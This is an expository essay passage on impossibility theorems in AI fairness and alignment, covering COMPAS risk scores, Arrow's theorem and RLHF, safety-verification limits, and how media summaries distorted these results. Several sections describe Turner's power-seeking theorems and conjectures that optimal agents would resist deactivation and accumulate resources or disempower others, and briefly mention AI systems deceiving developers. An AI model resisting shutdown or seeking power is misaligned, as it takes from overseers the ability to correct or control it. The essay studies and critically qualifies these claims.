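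Shutdown is like any single room in this count, since each is the best end state in only one case out of four. The robot usually ends up in a room because the modeller chose to include three rooms and only one off state. If the modeller distinguished being switched off in three different positions, there would be six end states, three of them off, and the robot would end up off in half the cases.

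### A tendency, with exceptions a designer can choose

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, outside two exceptions, no score meets their conditions, so searching harder won't find one. A single counterexample would refute their theorem. The power-seeking theorems, by contrast, are consistent with a reward function that makes shutdown optimal. The robot goes to the switch in six of the 24 arrangements, and a designer who wants that behaviour needs only one of them.

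The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they have not proved it. They also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Even under these assumptions, seeking power can be suboptimal for most reward functions, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so a few very large rewards can raise the power of a state that most reward functions don't favor.

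Several later theorems build on this model. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that such theorems do not show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

### Arrow's theorem

The aggregation theorems are about disagreement between people. Developers train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which raters compare the system's responses, developers fit a reward function to the raters' choices, and further training pushes the system towards responses with high rewards. When the raters disagree, this process has to combine their preferences.

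In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem about combining rankings. His conditions, for three or more options, are as follows:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Transitivity*: the result is consistent, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
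- *Pareto*: if everyone ranks A above B, the rule does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: where the rule places A relative to B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Majority voting, the obvious candidate, fails transitivity. Here are three raters ranking three responses:

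| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so the majorities form a cycle and no response is best.

The same cycle gives most of the proof for rules in general. No consistent ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so any rule must overrule at least one of the three majorities. If, for example, it ranks B at least as high as A when only rater 2 prefers B, then by independence it must do so whenever rater 2 prefers B to A and the other two prefer A to B.

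Now suppose rater 2 changes to the ranking B, A, C, and raters 1 and 3 change to A, C, B. No rater has changed their order of A and B, so by independence the rule must still place B at least level with A. Everyone prefers A to C, so the Pareto condition puts A above C, and transitivity then puts B above C. But only rater 2 prefers B to C. By independence again, the rule must rank B above C whenever rater 2 prefers B to C and the other two prefer C to B. Similar steps extend rater 2's power to every pair, which makes rater 2 a dictator. If the rule overrules one of the other majorities instead, the same argument leads to a dictator.

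Rules that avoid both cycles and dictators violate some other condition. The *Borda count* awards two points for first place and one for second. If three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins by seven points to A's six. If the two raters move C to the bottom, making their ranking B, A, C, then A wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B. The rule therefore violates independence, and people can reasonably disagree about how much that matters.

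### Applying Arrow to human feedback

The preprint *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF by treating the raters as voters and exchanges with the system as the options. This is a natural translation, but Mishra's conclusion that there is no "unique" voting rule for aligning AI democratically departs from the theorem. Arrow proved that no voting rule meets all of his conditions, and there are many rules that each fail at least one.

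Mishra's numerical example also contains a mistake. In it, 30 per cent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. A plurality vote selects output 2, which has 45 per cent of first choices, not output 1 as he reports. Output 1 wins if the vote count eliminates output 3, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its votes. The example is the three-rater cycle with unequal weights, since 55 per cent prefer 1 to 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3 and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1.

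Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about private choices. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If Prude decides whether he reads it himself, nobody reading it must rank above Prude reading it. If Lewd decides whether he reads it himself, Lewd reading it must rank above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and let at least two people decide their own private matters.

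Mishra infers from this that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" and that any system trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. That goes well beyond Sen's theorem, under which only some combinations of preferences cause a conflict. The preferences in Mishra's own example do not, so the example fails to illustrate the theorem, though the theorem still holds. One rater ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The overall ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both of the choices that Mishra wants to protect, as well as the raters' shared preference for statement 3 over statement 1.

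In Arrow's setting every voter ranks all the options, but in real training data no rater does. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu 2024) models a rule that receives only a random sample of rankings, each showing how one person ranks the possible outcomes of one issue, and must produce a ranking for every issue. Qiu proves that when issues have three or more outcomes and every combination of rankings is a permitted result, no rule satisfies probabilistic versions of the Pareto and independence conditions together with a convergence condition. If only some combinations are permitted, perhaps because a language model could not implement the rest, the impossibility depends on whether at least one issue has a particular cyclic structure. Qiu shows that this structure is necessary and sufficient for a strong version of the result, so the exceptions are known, as they are for the fairness theorems.

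The impossibility result does not cover issues with only two outcomes. For these, majority voting on a large enough sample is very likely to come within a small margin of the best permitted result. Arrow's problem doesn't fully disappear in RLHF, though, even when raters just choose the better of two responses, as they often do. The three-rater cycle can be written as three two-way questions, and if the answers must form a consistent ranking, no permitted result follows all three majorities. Following them all would match six of the nine individual judgements, while the ranking A, B, C matches five, the most any consistent ranking can. Majority voting in Qiu's sense gets close to five out of nine, but it still overrules two of the three raters on one question.

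Arrow's theorem and its relatives closely match the fairness theorems in form, but the fairness theorems apply to the data in front of a court, so for a tool like COMPAS in Broward County the conflict was already there. Arrow's theorem applies to a rule that must handle every possible set of rankings, and a particular set of raters may never produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Real raters do not rank at random, so this doesn't estimate how often cycles occur, but it shows that Arrow's theorem can be true while a given developer's raters have a clear majority ranking.

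### Eckersley's link to the fairness theorems

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) is one of the few papers that mention both literatures. He presents several impossibility theorems from ethics and traces them to competing objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. He notes that work on fair decision-making is already producing impossibility results, and cites both fairness theorems. He also lists criminal risk scores among the systems that face this problem, because they trade off the risk to society against the harm that imprisonment does to defendants and their families.

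However, he makes the link in one sentence, and his proofs don't use the fairness theorems. He also sets Arrow's theorem aside because it depends on constraints that may not apply to AI systems, such as having no way to compare different people's preferences. Most of his argument comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. For example, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius found four plausible conditions that no ranking of populations can satisfy together. One is that an outcome does not get worse when everyone in it becomes better off and extra people with good lives are added. Together, the conditions produce a cycle of outcomes, much like the three raters' preferences.

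Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objectives of high-stakes systems, and he proves a lower bound on it. Suppose that a set of ethical conditions forms a cycle of *n* comparisons, and that a system gives each comparison a probability instead of treating it as settled. Then at least one condition must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. In the three-rater cycle, if each rater's ranking has a one-third chance of being correct, then A is better than B with probability two-thirds, as is B than C and C than A. Each comparison therefore fails with probability one-third, which is the bound for *n* = 3, and lowering that probability for one comparison raises it for another.

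The fairness theorems rest on different mathematics. Their conflict comes from an equation that ties error rates to base rates, not from a cycle of rankings. So Eckersley is right that both involve competing objectives, but his result about uncertainty does not resolve the conflict over COMPAS. He also suggests a connection with power-seeking, conjecturing that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others.

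### Limits on guaranteed safety

*The Alignment Trap* is a June 2025 preprint that lists no journal or conference. Its author was still working on computer-checked versions of the main proofs. Its clearest result concerns checking whether a policy is perfectly safe, meaning it causes no harm on any input. The result assumes a system flexible enough to compute any yes/no function on a given set of inputs, and a checker that must be right about every possible policy.

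Given a logical formula with yes/no variables, the proof builds a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. Checking that the policy is perfectly safe therefore means checking that the formula is true for every input, which is a *coNP-complete* problem. A single counterexample shows that the formula is not always true, but no known method can quickly confirm every formula that has none. With 100 variables, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> inputs to try.

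This result limits our ability to check whether a policy is safe, but safe policies may still exist. Some are easy to check, such as one that refuses every request. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar kind of result, separate from their impossibility theorem, when they showed that finding certain fair scores is NP-complete.

The preprint extends the result to policies that may make a few errors, but only if the tolerance is below the smallest possible nonzero error rate. With 20 yes/no variables and equally likely inputs, a policy that fails on a single input has an error rate of about one in a million. A tolerance below that still requires a policy to make no errors. The preprint gives error rates above 1 per cent as an example of what people can verify.

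A bolder claim in the same preprint is that safe policies have *measure zero*, meaning that a policy chosen at random has zero probability of being safe. The proof sketch in the main text has a gap. It relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe policies being infinitely thin, and on small changes that push a policy across it. This argument works for policies on the boundary, but a policy well inside the safe region would stay safe after a small enough change. In a simulation included as support, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) had a hazard rate under 1 per cent. The simulation used simpler policies and a looser safety standard than the theorem, so this result does not refute the theorem, but it is poor support for the claim that safe policies have measure zero.

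*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* makes a narrower claim about language models. A model's *support* is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. The paper assumes that alignment training makes harmful responses rarer without removing any of them from the support. It also assumes a filter that can query the model at most *q* times per prompt before selecting a response. The main proposition is that for any fixed *q*, there is a level above zero below which no such filter can reduce the rate of harmful responses.

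A simple case shows why. Suppose the filter draws *q* independent responses to a prompt and returns one of them. If each is harmful with probability *h*, all of them are harmful with probability *h<sup>q</sup>*, in which case even a filter with perfect judgement has nothing safe to return. With *h* at 10 per cent, this happens once in 10,000 prompts when *q* is 4, and once in ten billion when *q* is 10. A filter with worse judgement would return harmful responses more often. So the probability of harm has a floor above zero, but the proposition alone doesn't show whether that floor is high enough to matter.

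The restriction to the model's own responses is essential, because a filter that could always answer with a fixed refusal would bring the harmful rate to zero, although it would be as useless as a score that gives every defendant 45 per cent. The paper states that its results "do not claim that alignment is impossible". It also says that the code will be released "upon acceptance", which suggests that the paper had not completed peer review.

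One could write this proposition in the same form as a fairness theorem, as a list of conditions that cannot all hold together: the support stays the same, the filter has limited queries, the filter returns one of the model's responses, and harm never occurs. But people want only the last condition for its own sake, and the other three describe a method. A developer who finds a different method gives up no principle, whereas dropping predictive parity or error-rate balance leaves some people with a legitimate complaint.

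### The results side by side

| | Conditions | Conclusion | Main exceptions | What is idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness theorems | Calibration and both balance conditions; or predictive parity and error-rate balance | No tool meets the whole list when base rates differ | Perfect prediction; for predictive parity and error-rate balance, also a PPV of 100% in both groups | Recorded outcomes stand in for conduct; each decision stands alone |
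| Power-seeking theorems | An optimal agent; one set of options contains a copy of another | Leaving ties aside, at least half the rearrangements of any rewards favour the larger set | Individual reward functions, including ones that designers choose; environments without the symmetry | The agent observes a finite world completely; all rearrangements have equal weight |
| Arrow's theorem | Unrestricted domain, transitivity, Pareto, independence, non-dictatorship | No rule meets all five | Only two options; some restricted sets of preferences | Everyone ranks every option; strength of preference does not count |
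| Checking perfect safety | A flexible system; no harm on any input | No known method is fast for every policy | Policies that are simple to check; looser tolerances | The hardest possible policy sets the standard |
| Filtering with unchanged support | Limited queries; the filter returns one of the model's responses | The harmful rate stays above zero | Fixed refusals; training that removes harmful responses altogether | Every response is clearly harmful or clearly safe |

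## How headlines and titles changed the claims

Kleinberg and colleagues posted their theorem online in September 2016, and Chouldechova posted hers in October. By January 2017 a public defender's office was recommending the research, by way of a news article, as support for challenges to COMPAS. The claim changed at each step. Claims about the power-seeking theorems later changed in a similar way, although the authors did part of the shortening themselves.

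### The Washington Post article

On 17 October 2016, Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in the Washington Post that it was "actually impossible" for a risk score to meet both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's. That sentence stated no conditions, but a few paragraphs later they gave the main one, that base rates differ between the groups. In their version of the data, the base rates were 52 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, and the false positive rates were 42 and 22 per cent.

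The headlines and titles didn't mention the exception for perfect prediction. The omission hardly matters for COMPAS, since 22 per cent of defendants with the lowest score reoffended and 19 per cent of those with the highest score did not.

The article also made a less obvious change to what Northpointe's standard requires. It introduced the standard using the ten COMPAS scores, each of which meant roughly the same for black and white defendants. To explain the conflict, it then merged the scores into two categories, low and medium-or-high. The argument works for two categories, unless everyone in the higher one reoffends, but it doesn't work for ten scores, as the invented groups A and B showed. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a calibrated score can't have equal error rates.

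The researchers said they would keep the standard that a score of seven should mean the same thing for every race, because they found it hard to call a rule equitable otherwise. But they warned against treating ProPublica's findings as "an unfortunate but inevitable outcome", because courts could look for policies that did less harm to the people wrongly flagged.

### ProPublica's headline

In December 2016 ProPublica reported on the research under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The theorems show that two standards conflict, so the headline follows only if bias means unequal error rates and the tool has to keep predictive parity. A tool could equalize error rates instead, but its positive predictive values would then differ between groups, which Northpointe could have called bias. The headline is defensible if it means that every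 imperfect tool is open to some charge of bias when base rates differ, but the article's first sentence was about the particular bias ProPublica had found in COMPAS.

That sentence also attributed the bias to "the test's design". The design did contribute, since Northpointe aimed for equal accuracy across races, but the conflict arises only because the base rates differ. The article explained this further down, where Kleinberg told ProPublica that the two definitions can't both hold for populations with "unequal base rates".

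According to ProPublica, four groups of scholars had independently concluded that the standards of fairness conflict, but they disagreed about what to do. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist whose paper with Moritz Hardt and Eric Price proposed equal error rates as a definition of nondiscrimination, told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Corbett-Davies and colleagues, another of the four groups, preferred that a score mean the same thing for everyone. The headline omitted this disagreement, which the mathematics can't settle.

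The article also mixed up denominators. It reported that white defendants rated low-risk were far more likely to face new charges than black defendants with similarly low scores. ProPublica's own counts show the reverse: 461 of 1,600 white defendants rated low-risk had a new arrest, or 29 per cent, compared with 532 of 1,522 black defendants, or 35 per cent. ProPublica had found that white *reoffenders* were more likely than black reoffenders to have been rated low-risk.

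The article made a similar slip when it explained PPV using mammograms. It said that a test that finds most breast cancers has positive predictive value, but such a test has a low FNR. Readers who learned the terms from the article would have had trouble following the theorems, which depend on distinguishing these rates.

### Chouldechova's changed cutoffs

Despite its headline, the same article reported that "a modest change" to COMPAS could reduce how many black defendants were wrongly flagged. Chouldechova had changed how scores were converted into ratings so that the ratings were wrong equally often for black and white defendants. ProPublica reported that the tool's accuracy stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for black defendants.

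The percentages are PPVs, the share of positive predictions that were right. If they are read as the share of all ratings that were right, this sounds like an improvement with no trade-off and seems to contradict the theorem. In the Broward counts, that overall share was 67 per cent for white defendants and 64 per cent for black defendants.

The unchanged figure for white defendants suggests that Chouldechova left their cutoff alone and raised the one for black defendants. With a higher cutoff, fewer people get a higher-risk rating, and those who still get one are more likely to reoffend, so the PPV rises. ProPublica did not publish the cutoffs, but its earlier counts give a good idea of the effect. The table shows what would happen if black defendants had exactly the same error rates as white defendants:

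| Black defendants | As published | With white defendants' error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher-risk | 2,174 | 1,415 |
| Rated higher-risk, no new arrest | 805 | 421 |
| Rated low-risk, new arrest | 532 | 907 |
| PPV | 63% | 70% |
| Share of all ratings that were right | 64% | 64% |

The resulting PPV is close to the 69 per cent that ProPublica reported. The tool would wrongly flag about 384 fewer black defendants but miss about 375 more black reoffenders. ProPublica wrote that the research raised the possibility of such a revision "without sacrificing the ability to predict future crimes". The phrase is fair if it refers to the total number of correct ratings, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the tool would catch as many reoffenders.

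The change is consistent with Chouldechova's theorem because it gives up predictive parity. The gap between the PPVs grows from 4 points to 10, so a higher-risk rating would mean something noticeably different for black and white defendants. ProPublica did report that the predictions were no longer the same for all races. Chouldechova told ProPublica that equal outcomes would require courts to "treat people differently", since two defendants with the same score could get different ratings. The change reverses Northpointe's choice between the two standards, though it is reasonable to call it modest as a change to the software.

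So the disparity in error rates was inevitable only if the tool kept predictive parity. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

### The Wisconsin public defender's post

In January 2017 the Wisconsin State Public Defender, the state agency that provides lawyers for poor defendants, summarized ProPublica's article on its website. Its post, *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*, began by announcing new research "to support a racial bias challenge to COMPAS". The post kept the condition about different arrest rates by quoting ProPublica, but left out the researchers' disagreement about which standard to prefer and all of Chouldechova's work on cutoffs. It also repeated, almost word for word, the false sentence about white defendants rated low-risk.

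The post quotes ProPublica's article as saying that predictive parity leads to disparities in who is "classified as high risk", but the article now reads "incorrectly classified as high risk". Without "incorrectly", the complaint would be about the share of each group rated high risk, which is a much weaker objection when the groups reoffend at different rates. ProPublica may have added the word after the post went up, so the omission is not necessarily the agency's fault.

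The theorem is also hard for a defence lawyer to use. If every realistic tool with equal PPVs has unequal error rates in a place like Broward County, then unequal error rates don't show that COMPAS is worse than its competitors. The changed cutoffs, which the post omitted, would probably be more useful to a lawyer, since they suggest that a court could wrongly flag far fewer black defendants using the same scores.

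One reader commented below the post that the latest study apparently showed COMPAS to be less than 60 per cent accurate for minority defendants. The positive predictive value for black defendants was 63 per cent, higher than for white defendants. A single comment is weak evidence of how lawyers or the public understood the research, but it shows how much a reader's understanding could differ from the original result after three steps.

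### The power-seeking paper and its summaries

The shortening of the power-seeking theorems starts with Turner and colleagues' title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The title keeps the restriction to optimal policies but omits the requirement that the environment have certain symmetries. It also uses "tend" and "power" in technical senses that a reader could not guess from the words alone.

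The abstract does mention the symmetries, partly because a reader of an earlier version found a counterexample to a sentence containing the words "always robustly instrumental". Turner agreed that the sentence was poorly worded and emphasized the symmetries more in the new abstract.

The paper's discussion section goes further than its theorems. There, the authors conclude that hypothetical real-world agents that maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. In the next sentence, they explicitly conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. A page later, they warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But the theorems include no separate quantity called resources, and no other agents who could lose them.

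Turner himself shortened the result a year later. In the abstract of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli summarize the earlier paper as showing that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. This leaves out the symmetries the result depends on. If the robot at the fork could reach one room and three different off states, the environment would still be fully observable, but three-quarters of the ways to assign four different rewards to those end states would favour switching off. Turner and Tadepalli do warn in the next sentence of the abstract that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be close to optimal.

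*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by other researchers, summarizes the existing theorems even more briefly, as showing that "most reward functions incentivize reinforcement learning agents" to seek power. Omitting "optimal" is partly excusable, because the sentence also cites the 2022 paper, which extends the result to many agents that are not optimal. But "incentivize" can mean either that power-seeking would earn the most reward or that training with that reward would produce an agent that seeks power. The theorem about optimal policies supports only the first meaning. The 2023 paper then examines the gap between the two by modelling which goals an agent might learn from its training rewards.

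The least careful of these summaries is Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*. It describes the 2021 paper as formalizing the idea that intelligent agents would seek "resources and power", and as showing that this tendency emerges mathematically in "many realistic environments". That turns the conjecture about resources into part of the result. The word "realistic" has some basis in the paper, because the authors assert in their conclusion that many real-world environments have the required symmetries, but they did not prove this.

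### Turner's corrections

In September 2021, before the paper appeared at NeurIPS, Turner gave an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He called maximizing an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from advanced AI. At the time, he still concluded from the theorems that very few objectives would lead a maximizing system to choose a non-catastrophic outcome, which he saw as a reason not to build one.

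He later made a different criticism, which undercut the alarming conclusion. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that trained agents do not usually come to want reward. If developers reward a robot for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever internal processes led it to recognize and collect trash. The robot need not end up valuing the reward signal, or ranking outcomes by how much reward they would bring. If he is right, we can't work out how many trained agents would seek power by counting reward functions.

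A 2023 revision of the power-seeking paper acknowledges in a footnote that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and that this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper had a nearly identical note. But the revision kept the original title and the abstract's main claims.

Turner was much blunter outside the formal papers. On 16 May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post where he had presented an early version of the theory. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He also warned that the post could harm readers' intuitions about alignment unless they had already absorbed his argument about reward.

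Turner has also described the optimal-policy setting as misleading for thinking about alignment. A commenter had told him so in an earlier online discussion, arguing that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and reveal little about real agents. Turner disagreed at the time, but later said this had been a serious error and had made his work much less useful.

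Turner did not withdraw the mathematics of the power-seeking theorems, and he still thinks they are informative about agents that choose actions by how much they value the outcomes. Before announcing the 2022 paper, which he considers more realistic, he worried that publicizing it would reinforce mistaken ideas about AI systems as maximizers. By March 2024 he was also concerned about policy, writing in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) that some proposals then being put to politicians in Washington seemed to rest on unsound arguments about AI risk. He was mainly criticizing a different argument, about AI systems that deceive their developers, so the memo is not evidence that anyone had based a proposal on the theorems.

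Public accounts of the fairness theorems dropped the conditions within three months, as the claim passed from researchers to journalists to a legal office. ProPublica's headline left out the base-rate condition and the changed cutoffs, but the article included both. The power-seeking theorems were corrected more slowly, largely by Turner, who had done the most to develop them. His bluntest statement appeared about a year and a half after the NeurIPS paper. Outside criticism followed, including Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which examined whether the theorems support claims of existential risk.

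The two misreadings also need different corrections. A reader misled by "mathematically inevitable" needs to know the conditions that the phrase omits: unequal base rates, imperfect prediction and a decision to keep predictive parity. Supplying every condition of the power-seeking theorems would not answer Turner's objection, because a reader could know them all and still wrongly assume that a trained system's goals look like its reward function.

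## Whether the formal terms capture fairness and danger

A theorem about risk scores supports a conclusion about fairness only if fairness requires the theorem's conditions. Likewise, a theorem about power supports a conclusion about danger only if power, as the theorem defines it, is dangerous. Philosophers have challenged both assumptions without disputing the proofs.

### Hedden's coins

Several scholars have concluded from the fairness theorems that unfairness is unavoidable. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, for example, wrote that "Race neutrality is not attainable". Hedden (2021) disagrees in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He considers eleven statistical standards, including all those in the theorems, and argues that only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

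He takes a prediction that is plainly fair and checks which standards it violates. In his example, everyone gets a biased coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the person's score and predict heads whenever it is above 50 per cent. No method could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in.

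Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with an 80% chance of heads | 10 (8 heads) | 5 (4 heads) |
| Coins with a 20% chance of heads | 10 (2 heads) | 15 (3 heads) |
| Base rate | 10 of 20, or 50% | 7 of 20, or 35% |
| PPV | 8 of 10, or 80% | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| FPR | 2 of 10, or 20% | 1 of 13, or 8% |
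| FNR | 2 of 10, or 20% | 3 of 7, or 43% |

The scores are calibrated and the PPVs are equal, so by Chouldechova's theorem the error rates must differ. Among people whose coins land tails, those in room A are 2.6 times as likely as those in room B to get a wrong prediction. This ratio is larger than the one ProPublica found between black and white defendants, but it is hard to name anyone the method treats unfairly.

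Hedden's own numbers go further, because his rooms have equal base rates. Room A has 12 coins with a 75 per cent chance of heads and eight with a 12.5 per cent chance, while room B has ten at 60 per cent and ten at 40 per cent. Half the coins in each room land heads, so the fairness theorems don't force any conflict. The results still differ between the rooms:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
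| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31% | 48% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

Predicting from the labels now violates ten of the eleven standards, all except calibration within groups. The gaps between the rooms arise because most of the coins in room A are easy to predict, while every coin in room B has a chance of heads close to 50 per cent. More information couldn't narrow the gaps, because the labels already contain everything anyone could know before the toss.

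In the COMPAS dispute, this argument counts against both ProPublica's standard of equal error rates and Northpointe's standard of predictive parity. The surviving standard is closer to the one that Corbett-Davies and colleagues defended, under which a score of seven should mean the same thing for every race. A tool can always meet that standard, if only by giving everyone their group's base rate as a score. So if Hedden is right, the theorems, though true, don't show that every tool must be unfair.

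Hedden spends less time defending calibration than criticizing the other standards. He argues that if a score of 70 per cent is stronger evidence of reoffending for one group than for another, anyone using the score has to treat the groups differently. Even calibration can conflict with another attractive standard, that a fair tool should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the coins in room A have a 10 per cent chance of heads and those in room B a 30 per cent chance. The scores can then be calibrated within each room only if they are based on the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up the other standard.

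He also limits his conclusion. Unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong, such as a tool's reliance on a stand-in for race, and a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision or have bad effects in an unjust society. He compares this to a congestion charge, which may burden poorer drivers most. The best remedy may be to keep the charge and cut poorer people's taxes. But where no separate remedy is feasible, he accepts that there may be good reason to modify or abandon a fair tool. ProPublica's complaint about people who were jailed and did nothing further wrong could therefore be consistent with his argument, as a complaint about how courts use the scores.

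### Are people like coins?

Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, affects how others treat people and what facts about them end up in a criminal record. He replies that even an artificial case shows that a standard isn't always necessary for fairness, if the case is fair and violates the standard.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that reply but think it proves less than it seems to. A coin's label describes that coin, and someone could in principle check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. COMPAS has to estimate a defendant's risk from what similar people did, because nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times and count the arrests. Predictions of this kind may have to meet extra conditions.

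Viganò and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that sets a customer's premium. One model uses only the customer's own driving record. The other uses the records of people of the same age and sex, so the customer may pay more because of how strangers drive. They argue that the second model fails to treat the customer as an individual, and they consider this wrong unless there is a good enough reason. For example, a doctor in an emergency may use statistics about a patient's group if this makes the patient more likely to survive.

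Better predictions might provide such a reason for courts, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equal error rates could be what makes it proportionate. Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden's coin example leaves open whether fairness requires equal error rates for tools like COMPAS.

The weak point is the moral distinction itself. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that judging someone by their own record also relies on generalizing, since it assumes that people who behaved a certain way before will do so again. Viganò and colleagues answer that generalizing from a person's own past still differs from generalizing from other people's behaviour. That seems right, but a defendant's past arrests mean little to a court without some idea of what usually happens to people with similar records.

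This reply works less well against Hedden's second version of the example. He imagines assigning real people at random to the two rooms, each with a score that matches their true chance of reoffending. The scores could come from other people's data. The error rates may again differ between the rooms without anyone being treated unfairly because of their room. Viganò and colleagues could still object that nobody can check whether a score matches an individual's true chance, or that rooms lack the social importance of race. The first objection applies to every tool that courts use, and the second concerns race rather than where the data come from.

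Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, defends a more modest use of error rates, which is to compare the ratio of the FPR to the FNR across groups. If the ratio is much higher for one group, the people who built or use the tool may be treating false alarms about that group as less serious. In Broward County the ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool erred towards wrongly flagging black defendants and wrongly clearing white ones.

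Loi and Heitz (2022) report in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that Hellman thinks equal predictive accuracy mainly concerns what people should believe, while a court has to decide what to do. Hedden notes that Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof. This caution is necessary because in the invented coin example the ratio is 1 in room A and 0.18 in room B, even though the same rule applied to everyone. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason to investigate how a court chose its cutoff and whether the tool's information is equally good for both groups.

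### Whether calibration is a requirement

Hedden doesn't reject calibration as a requirement of fairness, but others doubt that fairness always requires it. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be judged differently.

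Loi and Heitz argue that whether the formal terms capture fairness depends on how people use the scores. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, using a definition from Lippert-Rasmussen. The most relevant part of that definition here is whether a practice makes one group worse off than another.

In their first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely each of them is to enjoy a film. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of enjoying the film is *p*, watching is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so it makes sense to watch whenever *p* is above 50 per cent. If all values of *p* are equally common, someone who follows this rule with accurate estimates gains 0.25 per film on average.

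Ann's scores are accurate, but the service's scores for men are not. Bob follows the same rule, and unless his scores happen to fall on the right side of 50 per cent every time, he will watch some films he should skip or skip some he should watch, and so gain less than Ann does. If the service does this to men in general, it discriminates against them.

Equal error rates wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose the service wrongly recommends as many films to men as to women, but the men have about a 10 per cent chance of enjoying theirs and the women about 40 per cent. Each bad recommendation then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by only 0.2.

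In the second case, a judge uses ratings of high or low risk to decide who gets parole. Loi and Heitz count a harm of 1 for every person who stays in prison but would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. The judge sets different cutoffs for men and women to make the error rates equal. Men who would not reoffend then suffer the same average harm as women who would not. The PPVs differ when the base rates do, as Chouldechova's theorem implies, but this makes neither sex worse off, so there is no discrimination by this definition.

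The main version of the second case, about parole, does not directly conflict with Hedden's view. The standard that survives his argument applies to scores, and the scores in this version are calibrated, although the ratings are not. Hedden's own example violates equal PPV, and he mentions different cutoffs for different groups as a possible remedy. Loi and Heitz reply that the ratings are what matter to the prisoners, since the ratings determine who stays in prison. They also suggest a version with uncalibrated scores, which does conflict with Hedden's view.

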